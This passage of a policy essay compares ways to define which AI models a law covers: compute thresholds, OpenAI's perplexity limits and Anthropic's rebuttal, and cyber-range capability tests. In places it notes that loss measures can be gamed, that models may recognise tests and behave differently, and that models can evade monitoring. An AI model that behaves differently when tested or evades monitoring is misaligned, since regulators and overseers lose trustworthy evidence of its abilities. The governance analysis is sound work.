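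SB 53 aims to cover both models that pose a fixed level of risk and models at the frontier. Its definition of catastrophic risk is absolute, with a threshold of fifty deaths that doesn't change as models improve. But the law instructs the Department to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the Department does so, it will probably recommend a higher compute threshold at some point, which would exempt older models even if they could still help someone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler give one good reason to raise the threshold, which is that regulators may learn that models of a given size pose little risk. Without that evidence, the Department would be raising it only because the leading companies had started training larger models.

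The Department also has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law applies, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute does well on all three, while tests of a finished model's capabilities would do poorly on at least the first. The review may therefore change the threshold, but it is unlikely to replace compute as the measure.

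## Proposals to draw the line by measured capability

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train good models with less of it. A law could test the model's abilities instead. The EU AI Act formally does this already. Its test is for "high-impact capabilities", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but models below that line can also meet the test.

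### The most advanced models as a yardstick

The test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, regulators make the comparison with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but the article doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what to do if one model leads in coding and another in biology.

Because the definition compares a model with other models, the line rises whenever the best model improves. A model that could help a criminal break into a bank in 2025 can still do so in 2027, but by then it may be far behind the best models and no longer fit the definition. The clause that California's legislature dropped from SB 1047 avoided this by fixing the comparison at what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do in 2024.

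It is also unclear which models belong in the comparison. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models, the newest of which scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If unreleased models count, Fable 5.2 might not match the most advanced models, but excluding them would set the standard below what laboratories already have.

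The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
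- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth item is about measured ability. The first three describe how the developer built the model, and the last two describe how many people use it, so a mediocre but very popular model could qualify. The Annex sets no minimum scores or weights, which gives the Commission wide discretion and makes it hard for a provider whose model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations to predict whether it will be designated. A provider whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

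The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power. The most obvious candidate, DeepSeek's R1, came out in January 2025, about six months before the duties on model providers began to apply. The Commission would also need good evidence about a model that its provider had no obligation to report.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a single number for tracking how capable models are becoming. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that laboratories should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

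A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, in text it had not seen before. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2:

log-perplexity = (−ln 0.8 − ln 0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.92

perplexity = e^0.92 ≈ 2.5

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss in the scaling laws, and developers call it pretraining loss when they measure it before reinforcement learning.

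OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In a passage reproduced in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

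He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also suggested perplexity as the measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

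An advantage of perplexity over compute is that it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the FLOP. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment making this point by a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who was writing in a personal capacity. He noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

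However, perplexity is still a proxy, because predicting text well is not dangerous in itself. The proposal also requires developers to stop when they reach the limit, which is a very heavy duty. A crude compute threshold is tolerable when crossing it only means filing a report, but a crude perplexity limit could hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and an assessment of the proposal. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

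His first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. The scores below are from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the loss figures are from 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, both Chinese accounts of his post:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
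|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also singles out GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

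This is Kaplan's most damaging objection, and OpenAI's own data support it. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the older approach worked when larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities, because scaling laws let regulators roughly predict how good the next model would be.

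A regulator couldn't reproduce Anthropic's capability score without the company's help. Anthropic adapted its index from one by the research group Epoch AI, which uses a statistical method to combine results on many benchmarks into one score. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

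Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse although the model is no weaker. This would take almost no effort, whereas compute is much harder to disguise. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but they might disagree about subtler ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens.

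Honest developers would also have trouble comparing their scores. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, so only the second looks close to Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

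The third objection is that if the limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

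A limit could also leave companies with a stock of better but unused training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could use them all at once when the limit loosened. They still support the proposal as a first step if it has an independent adjudicator, because even a temporary delay leaves more time for safety work.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and he never proposed using it alone. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers both companies describe, but much harder to define. Two auditors given the same model and text should calculate the same perplexity, whereas they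 could easily disagree about how much the model had accelerated a laboratory's research.

### Breaking into a simulated company

A regulator could also test for a specific danger. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

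The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could do the same to a real company whose security staff were watching.

Testing a model with its safeguards off is right for a scope rule, because someone might steal the model or get around its refusals. The set-up error would matter more in court, since a company that had to stop selling its model over this result would argue that the model had passed an easier test than the one in the regulation.

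Another tester compared two of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, which involve finding unknown security holes in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through from planning to completion:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's hardest network | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every completed run |
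| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Results improved greatly on all but the elite challenges, but a legal threshold would have to be based on one of these rows. A rule covering any model that could compromise the institute's network would have covered GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that required success on half of the hard FrontierCyber challenges would have covered neither. The difficulty labels are also unreliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

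An easier test would have brought models under the law sooner. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of its end-to-end attack simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. So the choice between the institute's two networks would have changed which company the law first applied to and shifted the date by several months.

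The date also depends on who does the testing. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It reached this conclusion after a few days of internal evaluations under its own safety framework, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute's report, which supports that rating, came nearly four months later, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market. The institute may have had its results well before it published them, but a law that waited for publication would have been too late to affect that release.

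OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is a useful standard for a law because it covers a model when the evidence is uncertain. The institute's test required proof that the model had the dangerous capability. A legislature could combine the two by presuming that a model is dangerous once its scores on the developer's tests come close to the line, unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer would still have an interest in designing those first tests so that the model scores low.

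### The trouble with testing

Unlike a compute threshold, none of these tests can tell a developer before training whether the law will apply.

The result also depends on the tester's effort. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, if the tester lacked time, tools or the right instructions. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the British institute had received only shallow access to it. It added that users, with far more time and later techniques, might find abilities that such a tester had missed. A law would therefore need to set a minimum level of testing effort and allow retesting when better tools appear.

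Tests also saturate, meaning models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad exam published in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The practical ceiling is about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Saturation is a serious problem for the EU's definition, which requires regulators to compare models with the most advanced ones. If ten models score between 90% and 93%, the test can't show which of them match the leader. Saturation matters less for a rule about a fixed danger. The institute's hardest network may no longer separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but regulators don't need to tell them apart to apply a law that covers every model able to break in.

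Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a poor score is weaker evidence than it looks.

A legal threshold needs a named test and a named tester. If the law publishes the test, developers can train their models to do well or badly on it, and the results stop being useful. If the test stays secret, a company can't find out in advance whether it is breaking the law. A reasonable compromise is for the statute to name the ability, such as compromising a hardened network without human help, and for a public body to choose the tests and replace them when they no longer give useful results. Companies would then know the standard but not the exact questions, though courts would have to trust the public body's judgment.

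### Choosing which models to test

Thorough tests are expensive, mostly because experts have to build them, and no public body could run them on every model. Heim and Koessler's compute filter would reduce the number of models to test, and developers would know before training whether their models will have to be tested.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may now be too high to work as a filter. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that in a single training run, often far less. They include models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心. The state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether his figures do. If they do, a regulator using 10^26 to decide what to test would have missed some of the strongest models in the world. The EU's threshold is ten times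 lower and would probably have caught more of them.

A law could require testing for any model that meets one of several easily checked thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a set perplexity on a shared text, or a set score on a public capability index. The perplexity threshold would catch models whose developers had found more efficient ways to pretrain them, and the index would catch those improved through reinforcement learning, as o3 was. The thresholds would also be harder to game than a compute threshold alone, since a developer would have to avoid all of them. More harmless models would have to be tested, but that is reasonable if the only immediate duty is to take the test.

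A testing law would still miss some models, particularly those from small developers that never publish a score. It would therefore need a way for outsiders to get a model onto the list, as the EU's scientific panel can.
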